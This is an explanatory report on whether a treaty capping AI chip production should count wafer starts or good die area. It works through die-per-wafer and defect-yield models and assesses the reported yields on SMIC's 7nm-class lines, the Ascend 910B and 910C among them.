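# Counting wafer starts or good die area in a cap on AI chip production

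## From blank wafer to AI chip, and where a cap could count

AI chips are processors designed for the enormous amount of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three companies produce the specialised memory that sits beside them. Some researchers have therefore proposed that states limit AI chip production by treaty, as earlier treaties limited warships and warheads. Such a limit needs a unit that inspectors can count in a factory and that every signatory understands in the same way.

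The two obvious ways to cap AI chip production are to limit the number of silicon wafers that enter the most advanced production lines, or to limit the total area of the finished pieces of silicon that pass their tests. Factories discard part of what they make, and some discard far more than others, so two factories with the same wafer limit can produce very different amounts of working silicon. If nothing were discarded, either number would more or less determine the other, and negotiators could pick whichever was easier to check.

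### The production chain

A chip factory, or fab, starts from blank wafers. A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across on advanced lines, with an area of about 707 cm², and the fab makes many chips on it at once. Specialist suppliers grow and polish the discs. The fab keeps a stock of them and releases them into the line in batches, and each blank wafer that it releases is one wafer start. The industry quotes the capacity of a fab in wafer starts per month, though actual starts fall below that figure whenever orders are thin or machines are down. A cap aimed at AI would concern advanced nodes, meaning manufacturing processes of roughly the 7nm class or denser. (The "7nm" is a label for a generation of process. No part of the transistor need measure seven nanometres.)

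Months of processing follow. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed and drive impurities into the silicon to set its electrical properties. The fab repeats similar steps for each layer, building transistors at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above them. Isaacs (2025), testifying to the US Senate Finance Committee for the Semiconductor Industry Association, said that a wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and that the total reaches 1,000 to 1,500 by the time the silicon is a packaged product. Any of those steps can ruin a wafer. A few wafers crack in handling, a machine sometimes drifts out of tolerance and spoils a batch, and engineers remove wafers when measurements show they aren't worth the machine time to finish. The line yield is the share of started wafers that reach the end of the line.

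A finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles, the dies. Each is a complete circuit, and the ones that matter for AI are logic dies, which do the arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the maximum size of a single logic die at about 850 mm². Rectangles do not tile a circle, so the rim of every wafer holds incomplete, unusable dies, and narrow lanes between the dies have to stay free for the saw. This loss comes from geometry, so it is the same for all fabs making the same die, however good they are.

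The next step is wafer sort, an electrical test of every die before the wafer is cut. Fine probes touch the contacts of each die in turn while a tester runs a set of checks, producing a map of which dies passed and which failed. A speck of dust or a misprinted line can make a die fail. Defect density, written D, is the average number of defects per square centimetre that would make a die fail. A larger die is more likely to contain such a defect.

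Die yield is the share of dies on a finished wafer that pass wafer sort, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the pass rule. A die with one faulty block among many fails a strict rule but may pass a lenient one. Manufacturers often disable the faulty blocks and sell such dies as lower-grade products, a practice known as die harvesting. Policy writing can also use "yield" in a different sense. In the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, for instance, it means the number of usable chips per wafer, which depends on die size as well as faults, so two fabs with the same yield in this sense may lose very different shares of their dies.

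A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into separate dies, damaging a few. The good dies go on to packaging or into a die bank, a stock of finished but unpackaged dies.

Packaging joins one or more logic dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Logic and memory sit side by side on an interposer, usually a plain piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, and thousands of short connections carry data between them. Epoch AI gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell, which combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. The industry uses "chip" for both a bare die and a complete package; below, "AI chip" means the package. Some packages fail, and the good dies and memory in them are usually lost. Epoch AI expects this problem to grow as packages get bigger, because each extra die or memory stack can cause a failure and raises the value of what a failure destroys.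 Final test, at working speed and temperature, removes packages that do not perform and also catches a few die faults that wafer sort missed.

Fabs also make HBM and interposers from silicon, but on separate wafers and mostly using memory lines and older processes, so a limit on advanced-node logic would not cover them.

### Two places to count

A wafer cap limits wafer starts at advanced-node lines, so it applies at the beginning of the chain. A good-area cap limits good die area, which is the number of passing dies multiplied by the area of each, and it applies at wafer sort. Between these two points, area is lost to scrapped wafers, unusable rims and failing dies.

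Measuring the area of good dies, rather than counting them, accounts for differences in die size, which designers choose. Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Counting dies would treat the two chips alike, although the newer one contains about 40 percent less logic silicon.

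An example with invented yields shows how much wafer starts and good die area can differ. A fab starts 100 wafers, each with room for 140 whole dies of 4 cm², roughly the size of the dies in the Ascend 950. It scraps five wafers, and half the dies on the other 95 fail at wafer sort. It packages the good dies in pairs. For simplicity, the example assumes that no die breaks in cutting.

| Point in the chain | What drops out | What remains |
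|---|---|---|
| Wafer start (wafer cap) | nothing yet | 100 wafers |
| End of the line | 5 scrapped wafers | 95 finished wafers with 13,300 whole dies |
| Wafer sort (good-area cap) | 6,650 failing dies | 6,650 good dies, or 26,600 cm² |
| Packaging and final test | 133 of 3,325 packages | 3,192 AI chips |

The 100 blank wafers had a combined area of about 70,700 cm², so 38 percent of the silicon ends up as good die area. Scrapped wafers account for about 3,500 cm² of the loss, rims and sawing lanes for about 14,000 cm², and failing dies for 26,600 cm². Failing dies are the loss that can make good die area differ so much between two fabs with the same product. If 80 percent of the dies passed, the same 100 wafer starts would give 42,560 cm² of good die area, 60 percent more, but the count under a wafer cap would still be 100.

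The two counts also differ in timing. A wafer that a fab starts in December reaches wafer sort the following year, so an annual wafer cap would count it in the first year and an annual good-area cap in the second. This difference matters when a treaty takes effect, because an advanced fab will already have months of production in progress. A wafer cap would miss those wafers, which were started before the treaty, unless negotiators wrote a rule for work in progress. A good-area cap would count them at wafer sort.

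### What researchers have proposed

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only two would cap chip production. Four of the other six would track new chips as they leave the factory, without limiting their number.

The more developed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit AI training above a fixed amount of computation. Chip production could continue under monitoring and would stop only at facilities that inspectors could not track. Under Article VI, paragraph 7, the Executive Council, which at first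 consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The paragraph addresses the risk of breakout, in which a state with a great deal of spare manufacturing capacity or a large chip stockpile leaves the agreement and builds superintelligence before anyone can stop it. A limit should still allow owners to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses.

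Scher and colleagues do not say what unit the Council would use for such a limit. They leave the precise definitions of AI chips and of the facilities that make them to a future annex, along with the monitoring methods. That is understandable in a draft, but the arms treaties they cite as precedents specified their units in the text. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Their monitoring plan would still put inspectors both where a wafer cap would apply and where a good-area cap would, because it runs from fabrication through the making of HBM and logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly.

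The draft does have a unit for computing capacity, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, the speed of a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip that began shipping in 2022. Scher and colleagues use the unit to decide which groups of chips must be in monitored facilities (anything above 16 H100-equivalents), but they do not tie the production limit to it. Doing so would make a large difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, so Huawei will make about a quarter as many. In H100-equivalents, the same output is 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. The same chip area can also provide different amounts of computing power, because nodes and designs differ. Epoch AI puts the N+3 process of SMIC, China's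 leading chip manufacturer, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's N3P at about 224 million.

The plainest reading of "production of AI chips" is a count of finished packages, the last step in a chain that begins with wafer starts. That reading is weak for a paragraph meant to prevent breakout, because good dies can be stored and packaged later. Epoch AI finds that HBM supply currently limits Huawei's output more than logic supply does, and that Huawei stockpiled large amounts of both logic wafers and HBM in 2024 and 2025. Under a cap on finished chips alone, a state in that position could stockpile dies for years without breaching the cap, then package them once it had the memory and had left the treaty. A cap on wafers or good die area would count the silicon before it was stockpiled.

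Counting early makes AI chips harder to recognise, because advanced lines also make other products, such as smartphone processors. Scher and colleagues consider today's AI chips easy to tell apart by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, though they concede that there is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other chips. A blank wafer has neither feature. The circuits are finished and can be examined at wafer sort, while the HBM is added only at packaging. A cap on wafer starts must therefore either cover everything that an advanced line makes or rely on the fab's account of what each wafer is for.

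Paragraph 7 of Article V in the MIRI draft bears on what "good" should mean, because it counts broken and defective AI chips as functional until officials certify their destruction. Scher and colleagues wrote this rule for chips that owners must register, and do not address dies that fail inside a fab. If negotiators applied the same rule to those dies, a fab would have to destroy its rejects under supervision before it could leave them out of its total. If it kept them, its net count would move closer to its gross count.

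The other proposal with a production cap, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), is more explicit that it counts chips. States would agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip, by computing density, memory bandwidth or benchmark results, and then allocate production quotas to their own manufacturers. The idea comes partly from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs, and partly from OPEC's coordination of oil output. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above set thresholds. They would also log every wafer batch on a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping data. Using wafers to check the chip count works only if someone knows how many good dies a wafer from that production line should yield.

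No cap on AI chip production is in force, and no known proposal from 2026 uses wafers or die area as its unit. In September 2026 President Trump played down the need to check AI development, citing the race with China (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). His summit with Xi Jinping later that month led to a channel for handling AI-related incidents but no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week, the US tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, which restricts buyers but doesn't limit what any country's fabs may produce.

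## How wafer area becomes good die area

The good die area that a fab produces is the product of five numbers:

good die area = wafer starts × line yield × dies per wafer × die yield × area per die

For the invented fab with 100 wafer starts, this formula gives 100 × 0.95 × 140 × 0.5 × 4 cm² = 26,600 cm² of good die area. Cost models for chips also multiply yields. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), which compares single-die processors with processors built from several dies, multiplies wafer yield, die yield, packaging yield and test yield to get the overall yield of a single-die chip. Of these, only wafer yield and die yield affect good die area.

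Line yield is the simplest factor. Scrapping a wafer loses every die on it, whether phone processors or AI dies, so a line yield of 95 percent reduces the good area of any product by 5 percent. The calculations below assume that no wafers are scrapped. Dies per wafer and die yield are harder to account for because both depend on die size.

### Dies per wafer

The usual approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

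N = πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use it with the result rounded down to a whole number. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die, which would be the right count if a fab could piece together scraps from the rim into extra dies. The second term subtracts the dies that the rim cuts through. It is the circumference of the wafer divided by the diagonal of a square die, or roughly one lost die for each diagonal's length of rim.

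A square die of 400 mm² is 20 mm on a side and has a diagonal of 28.3 mm. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², enough for 176.7 such dies. Dividing the wafer's circumference of 942 mm by the die's diagonal gives 33.3 dies lost at the edge, which leaves 143.

Large dies waste more area at the wafer's edge, just as large square tiles leave bigger gaps around the edge of a round floor. The edge loss is 11 percent of the wafer with 137 mm² dies, which are about the size of a phone processor. It rises to 19 percent with 400 mm² dies and 25 percent with 665 mm² dies.

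The formula is approximate. It treats dies as square and leaves out the saw lanes, unless A includes them. De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared several such formulas with exact counts for dies of different areas and shapes, and gave coefficients that bring them closer. For Nvidia's H100, which has an 814 mm² die, the formula gives 63 dies per wafer, while *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) uses 72. Inspectors with access to a fab would not need the formula or published counts, because the fab prints the same layout on every wafer of a given product and they could count the dies on a finished wafer.

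### Die yield when defects fall at random

Suppose that defects land on the wafer independently of one another, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die of area A, now in cm², then catches AD defects on average. Divide the die into a very large number n of tiny patches, each with a chance AD/n of containing a defect. The die passes only if every patch is clean, which happens with probability (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches

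Y = exp(−AD)

where exp(−AD) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power −AD. This is the Poisson yield model. A die that catches one defect on average still passes 37 percent of the time, because some dies catch two or three and others catch none. Doubling the area of a die squares its yield, so a fab that gets 70 percent from one die would get 49 percent from a die twice the size.

Epoch AI relied on this relationship in its 2026 study of Huawei, to explain why a phone chip is an easier place than an AI chip to try out a difficult new process. The Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor, has a die of 137 mm². If 70 percent of those dies passed, the same defect density would allow only about 12 percent of 800 mm² dies to pass. Epoch AI does not print the defect density behind the example, but it follows from the two figures for the phone die:

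D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 per cm²

An 800 mm² die then has a yield of exp(−0.26 × 8), or 12 percent.

Epoch AI chose the 70 percent as an example, so the 0.26 is an assumption and not a measurement of SMIC, whose reported yields are separate evidence. Small-die yields are also a poor guide to large-die yields, because a modest error in the small die's yield becomes a big error in the large die's. If 80 percent of the phone dies passed, the large die would have a yield of 27 percent, and if 60 percent passed, 5 percent.

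### Why clustering helps large dies

Defects on real wafers tend to cluster. A scratch may cross several neighbouring dies, or a dirty machine may drop particles on only one part of a wafer. Ten defects on the same die ruin only that die, whereas the same ten spread over the wafer could ruin ten. For a given average D, clustering therefore leaves more dies intact than the Poisson model predicts.

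An extreme case shows why the uneven spread of defects matters most for large dies. Suppose that half of a wafer has no defects and the other half has 0.52 per cm², which keeps the average at 0.26. The yield of a 137 mm² die would be about 75 percent, slightly above the Poisson figure of 70 percent. The yield of an 800 mm² die would be 51 percent, four times the Poisson figure, because nearly every large die in the clean half survives, and few in the other half would have worked even at the average defect density.

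More realistic models let D vary smoothly from place to place, apply the Poisson formula to each value and take the average. Murphy's model gives D a triangular distribution between zero and twice its mean. The result, in the form that *Theseus* (2024) uses for designing wafer-sized chips, is

Y = [(1 − exp(−AD)) / (AD)]²

The negative binomial model gives D a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves, and has an extra parameter α for the strength of the clustering:

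Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

A small α means defects cluster strongly. As α increases, the formula approaches the Poisson model. According to Semiconductor Digest, the US chip industry's 1997 technology roadmap adopted the negative binomial model. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) prefers it to Poisson because it accounts for clustering.

Recomputing Epoch AI's example takes two steps, since D has to be fitted again before it can be used on the large die. With α = 3, a yield of 70 percent at 1.37 cm² requires

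D = α(Y^(−1/α) − 1)/A = 3 × (0.70^(−1/3) − 1)/1.37 ≈ 0.276 per cm²

The yield of an 800 mm² die is then (1 + 0.276 × 8/3)^(−3), or 19 percent. That is about half as many good dies again as the Poisson model gives, from the same observation about the phone die. The other models fall on either side:

| Model | D that gives 70% at 137 mm² | Yield at 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.260 per cm² | 12% |
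| Negative binomial, α = 10 | 0.265 per cm² | 15% |
| Murphy | 0.269 per cm² | 17% |
| Negative binomial, α = 3 | 0.276 per cm² | 19% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 0.285 per cm² | 22% |

There is no standard value of α. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) gives 10 for a 7nm process, while Du and colleagues use 2 to 5 for the older 28nm process. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* treats clustering as negligible once α exceeds 4 or 5. That threshold seems too low for very large dies on a line with many defects, because even α = 10 gives 17 percent more good dies than Poisson in the last column. The Poisson model is still the most convenient for comparing fabs, as long as its results for large dies are treated as low estimates.

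### A defect density for a mature line

TSMC has published defect densities for its own lines. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reports that TSMC's 7nm process had 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after volume production started. Its first 5nm process had 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, and the company expected to get below 0.10 the next quarter. A value of 0.10 is therefore reasonable for a mature line of this class, and *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* uses it for the H100.

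A D of 0.10 may be somewhat high for TSMC today. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes a 2025 company chart showing defect density falling substantially for every recent generation as production ramps up, though the article gives no absolute values. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Nvidia's B200 assumed that 40 to 70 percent of the chip's roughly 800 mm² dies pass, most likely 60 percent. Under the Poisson model, 60 percent corresponds to a D of 0.064, and the full range runs from 0.045 to 0.115. These are also assumptions about yield, but they suggest that 0.10 is more likely to underestimate a mature line's yield than to overestimate it.

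Cutress suggests that part of the improvement at 5nm came from extreme ultraviolet lithography, a newer way of printing patterns with light, which replaced about four older steps with one. Each step can introduce defects. Because of export controls, SMIC doesn't have these machines, so a higher D on its lines would be unsurprising, but this isn't enough to estimate D.

Defect density, D, may differ between chips even within a single fab. According to WikiChip's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging*, TSMC began reporting defect densities for its 7nm process separately for phone chips and for high-performance dies of 250 mm² and above. Epoch AI's extrapolation from a phone die to an 800 mm² die assumes the same D for both.

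Whether a defect density is good also depends on the product. Cutress says a density below 0.5 defects per cm² is usually good. At 0.5, half of the 137 mm² dies would pass, but fewer than 4 percent of the 665 mm² dies would.

### The same wafer, six different areas

The table applies the Poisson model to one 300 mm wafer at each of the two defect densities. The die sizes are those of the Kirin 9020, the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 910C. Percentages in brackets are die yields, and the last column is the ratio of good area at the lower defect density to good area at the higher one.

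| Area per die | Whole dies per wafer | Good die area at D = 0.26 | Good die area at D = 0.10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 459 | 44,000 mm² (70%) | 54,800 mm² (87%) | 1.2 |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 20,200 mm² (35%) | 38,300 mm² (67%) | 1.9 |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 9,400 mm² (18%) | 27,400 mm² (51%) | 2.9 |

One wafer start can therefore produce between 9,400 and 54,800 mm² of good die area, or 13 to 78 percent of the wafer's area, so no single factor converts wafer starts into good die area.

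The ratio between two fabs has a simple form. If both make the same die and scrap the same share of wafers, everything except die yield cancels, and the cleaner fab gets

exp(A × difference in D)

times as much good area from each wafer. The difference here is 0.16 per cm² in every row. It gives the cleaner fab an advantage of about a quarter in phone processors and nearly threefold in 665 mm² dies, and the advantage would reach 3.6 at 800 mm². A conversion factor that negotiators worked out from phone chips would badly understate the gap in AI chips. Clustering narrows the gap without removing it: with the same two defect densities and α = 3, the ratio is 1.7 for the 400 mm² die and 2.1 for the 665 mm² die.

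Die size also changes how much good die area a fab gets from each wafer. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to depend much more on SMIC, and thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei gave it a smaller pair of dies than the Ascend 910C. At D = 0.26, that change would more than double the good area per wafer, even if the fab did not improve. Each wafer would produce about 25 two-die sets instead of about 7, although each set would be smaller. At D = 0.10, the same redesign would increase good area by only 40 percent. Designers therefore gain the most from small dies when the fab's defect rate is high, and a conversion factor based on last year's product could be wrong by a factor of two for the next one.

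These formulas describe dies that must be free of defects. Cerebras makes a 462 cm² AI chip that covers most of a wafer. At D = 0.10, the chance that such a chip has no defects is about one in 10²⁰. Cerebras can sell chips with defects because the design allows it to switch off small faulty cores.

Stacked dies need another adjustment. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching the Ascend line in 2030. If a fab bonds whole wafers together before cutting them, it cannot choose which dies are paired, and a two-layer stack works only if both dies are good. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from phone dies would work, but only about 1 percent of those made from 800 mm² dies, even if bonding never failed. A count of good dies before bonding would include many that would then be joined to bad ones. Fabs can avoid this loss by cutting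 the wafers first and bonding only dies that have passed tests.

Converting a wafer count into good die area requires the die size, the layout and an up-to-date defect density (D) for each product. Larger dies require a more accurate D. An error of 0.01 per cm² in D changes the estimated good area by about 1.4 percent for the 137 mm² die, 4 percent for the 400 mm² die and 7 percent for the 665 mm² die. For SMIC, the uncertainty in D is far larger than 0.01 per cm².

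## What is known about yields on SMIC's 7nm-class lines

SMIC doesn't publish yields for its 7nm-class lines or the number of wafers it starts on them. For months, analysts could only guess which process it had used for the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, until TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it from a teardown. Public yield figures come from unnamed people or analysts' models, and several are second-hand. The figures for the logic die in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C range from 20 to 50 percent.

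### The reported figures

In November 2024 Reuters reported a yield of about 20 percent for the Ascend 910C, which SMIC was due to mass-produce in 2025. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) relays that report and adds that the older Ascend 910B reportedly yielded 50 percent. The difference is odd because a 910C is two 910B dies in one package, and a production line should have only one yield for a given die.

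Packaging could account for the difference, but only if Huawei did something wasteful, such as pairing dies without testing them. If half the dies were good, a quarter of the untested pairs would contain two good dies. If packaging then ruined a quarter of those pairs, 19 percent of the finished chips would work. But wafer sort, which tests dies before packaging, is meant to prevent this, and nobody has reported that Huawei skips it.

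The Financial Times reported a higher figure on 24 February 2025. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen to "close to 40 per cent", from 20 percent about a year earlier. The newspaper defined yield as "the percentage of functional chips made on its production line", as quoted by Wccftech. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that the chip was the 910C, that the improvement had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent.

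That definition leaves unclear whether a "chip" is a die or a finished package, and whether a chip that runs below its intended speed counts as functional. The first ambiguity matters a lot. If 40 percent of potential packages survived every step, and packaging destroyed a quarter of those that reached it, then about 53 percent of the dies must have passed wafer sort.

Eleven days later the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disputed the Financial Times figure. Its *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives the most detailed public account of SMIC's yield. The 910B die is 665.61 mm², so about 80 fit on a wafer. A source told CSIS that roughly 16 of the 80 dies were fully functional, meaning that they had no defects or none that affected performance. An unknown number of the others worked with reduced performance,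 and the rest did not work.

This 20 percent is a die yield under a strict pass rule. Industry sources told CSIS that it had not risen to 40 percent, and CSIS suggested that the Financial Times's sources might have counted dies with reduced performance. If so, both figures could be correct, and about 16 more dies on each wafer would work imperfectly. CSIS also put the share of 910C packages that survived packaging at about 75 percent, and the two calculations above use that figure for packaging loss.

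Morgan Stanley's forecast, also from 2025, falls between the two. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* describes a snippet of the bank's report posted by a social media user. The bank expected the 910B's yield to be 30 percent by the end of 2025 and 70 percent by 2027, with room for 78 dies on a wafer. The pass rule behind these projections is unknown.

In late 2025 Bloomberg reported a yield of roughly 20 percent for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. These are for its Siyuan 590 and 690 processors, which SMIC makes on N+2, the second generation of its 7nm-class process. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* counts dies that miss their frequency or voltage targets as failures, along with dies that have defects. Neither Cambricon nor the report gives the size of the dies, and without it one can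 infer little about the production line from the yield. Under the Poisson model, a 20 percent yield would mean 0.20 defects per cm² for an 800 mm² die, but 0.40 for a 400 mm² die.

No yield figure is public for N+3, the third generation, or for the Ascend 950, which SMIC makes on it. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Kirin 9030, whose die is about 140 mm², and concluded that N+3 matches the density of TSMC's N6 process but is more complex and harder to control. Their findings give reasons to expect low yields, but a teardown can't measure yield because it examines a chip that passed and can't show how many others failed.

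### Which figures fit together

All the yield figures except the Cambricon one are for the same die, so the Poisson model can convert each into a defect density, D. Each D gives the yield SMIC should get from a 137 mm² phone processor, for which CSIS has a separate figure.

| Yield of the 665 mm² die | Origin | Implied D | Yield of a 137 mm² die at that D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | CSIS, March 2025 | 0.24 per cm² | 72% |
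| 30% | Morgan Stanley, for the end of 2025 | 0.18 per cm² | 78% |
| 40% | Financial Times, February 2025 | 0.14 per cm² | 83% |
| 50% | Reports on the 910B, 2024 | 0.10 per cm² | 87% |
| 70% | Morgan Stanley, for 2027 | 0.05 per cm² | 93% |

CSIS puts the yield of SMIC's phone processors at 50 to 70 percent. Only the 20 percent figure for the large die comes close to fitting that range. Clustered defects would improve the fit. With α = 3 in the negative binomial model, a 20 percent yield for the large die corresponds to 66 percent for the phone die, and 40 percent corresponds to 81 percent. The check is not independent, since CSIS supplied both numbers, and phone processors can also fail for using too much power. Still, if the large die yields 40 percent under a strict pass rule, the low yield of the much smaller phone dies needs explaining.

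The 50 percent figure has a different problem in that it implies a defect density of 0.10 per cm², about what TSMC reported for its own 7nm process. The figure may describe TSMC's production. Huawei bought 7nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024, and Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found logic dies from TSMC. A yield from those wafers would not measure SMIC's yield, and any estimate of SMIC's yield from the number of 910Cs Huawei shipped faces the same problem. Another possible explanation is that the reports used a lenient rule for which dies pass.

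Morgan Stanley's 70 percent yield estimate for 2027 looks too high for fully working dies. To reach it, SMIC would need about half the defect density that TSMC reported at 7nm, with worse equipment. The bank may have been counting dies that Huawei could sell with some parts switched off.

Differences in date can explain only some of the disagreement. The CSIS and Financial Times figures differ by a factor of two but are less than two weeks apart, which is too little time for SMIC's progress to explain the gap. Progress could explain Morgan Stanley's 30 percent, which was a forecast for nine months later.

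The sources of these figures also have interests that could bias what they report, but the direction of any bias is hard to guess. A report that the Ascend line had become profitable helps Huawei with customers who might otherwise wait for Nvidia chips. CSIS argues for stricter enforcement of US export controls and presents the low yield as one of their effects. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) also want stricter controls, but in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* they emphasise how many chips SMIC could make.

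The best-supported estimate is that about 20 percent of SMIC's 910B dies were fully functional in early 2025. Forty percent is a reasonable upper estimate, either under a more lenient pass rule or if the line has improved since.

### Why the yields are low

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print its finest patterns with deep ultraviolet light. A single exposure is too coarse for a 7nm-class chip. Notebookcheck describes the usual workaround, in which the fab prints a coarse pattern, deposits a thin film along the edges of the lines, and uses that film as a mask for narrower lines. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC does this twice to form the fins of N+3, the upright ridges of silicon that serve as the channels of its transistors. Each round halves the distance at which the pattern repeats, from 128 nm to 64 nm and then to 32 nm.

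Each extra printing pass requires another mask and another alignment, which is especially difficult in the metal wiring. According to Tom's Hardware, wiring yields can collapse abruptly once errors exceed the tolerance, whereas transistors tend to get worse gradually. Better machines would help, but export rules also limit which deep ultraviolet machines China can buy. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* gives the limit as an alignment accuracy of 1.5 nm, while the best machines achieve less than 1 nm.

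But repeated patterning can't fully explain N+2's yields, because TSMC's first 7nm process also did without extreme ultraviolet light and still achieved a low defect density. SMIC's other equipment probably accounts for much of the difference. CSIS found that the bottleneck at SMIC was American tools for etching, depositing films, and inspecting and measuring wafers. A fab without enough inspection tools finds out which step is causing defects late or not at all.

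SMIC has also had less practice than TSMC. It has made 7nm chips since July 2021, so the process is not especially new, but engineers improve a process largely by running wafers and studying the results. CSIS put SMIC's 7nm output at 20,000 wafers a month in early 2025, while heise gives about 1.3 million a month for TSMC across all its processes. Some of what SMIC has learned does not carry over to N+3, which relies more heavily on repeated patterning.

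Large dies lower the yield further, and Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei reduced the die size from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950. If the defect density stayed between 0.14 and 0.24 per cm², 38 to 58 percent of the smaller dies would pass. This estimate accounts only for the change in die size, and N+3 may well have more defects than N+2.

### Capacity, starts and the share for AI chips

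Estimates of SMIC's 7nm-class wafer capacity agree more closely than estimates of its yields. In early 2025 CSIS's sources said that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, using equipment that Huawei and two other firms had stockpiled to relieve its shortage of American tools. Patel and colleagues, writing that September for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated SMIC's capacity for 7nm and denser processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these estimates conservative.

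Actual starts are less certain. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), but that figure covers the whole company, which mostly makes older kinds of chip. The 7nm-class lines are probably at least as busy, because *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li 2026) describes a shortage, and a fab rarely leaves machines idle while customers are queuing. Year-end capacity still overstates the year's starts when a fab is expanding. If SMIC grew steadily from 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month during 2025, its capacity averaged about 32,500.

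Only a minority of these wafers carry AI chips. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to produce 7,000 wafers a month for Huawei's Ascend line in 2025, and 18,000 at best by 2027. The bank seems to have meant finished wafers, so starts would be slightly higher. Patel and colleagues' baseline scenario for Ascend requires at most 20,000 a month. They say this would provide millions of dies a month, which can't be right for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million 910C dies even if every one passes. The rest of SMIC's capacity goes to processors for phones, laptops, servers and telecoms equipment, and to AI chips from other designers such as Cambricon.

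Patel and colleagues attribute Ascend's small share of wafers partly to the poor yield of large dies, which makes phone processors a better use of a wafer for now. Higher yield would therefore increase the number of good dies on each Ascend wafer and give SMIC a reason to start more Ascend wafers.

SMIC may no longer be China's only source of 7nm-class wafers. Reuters has reported that Hua Hong, the country's second-largest contract chipmaker, can now make 7nm-class chips, with Huawei's involvement. Hua Hong expects to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Biren, which designs AI chips, intends to use the line. Huawei is also building its own fabs. No yields have been published for any of these lines, but a new line would probably start with lower yields than SMIC's.

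### Good die area per wafer and per month

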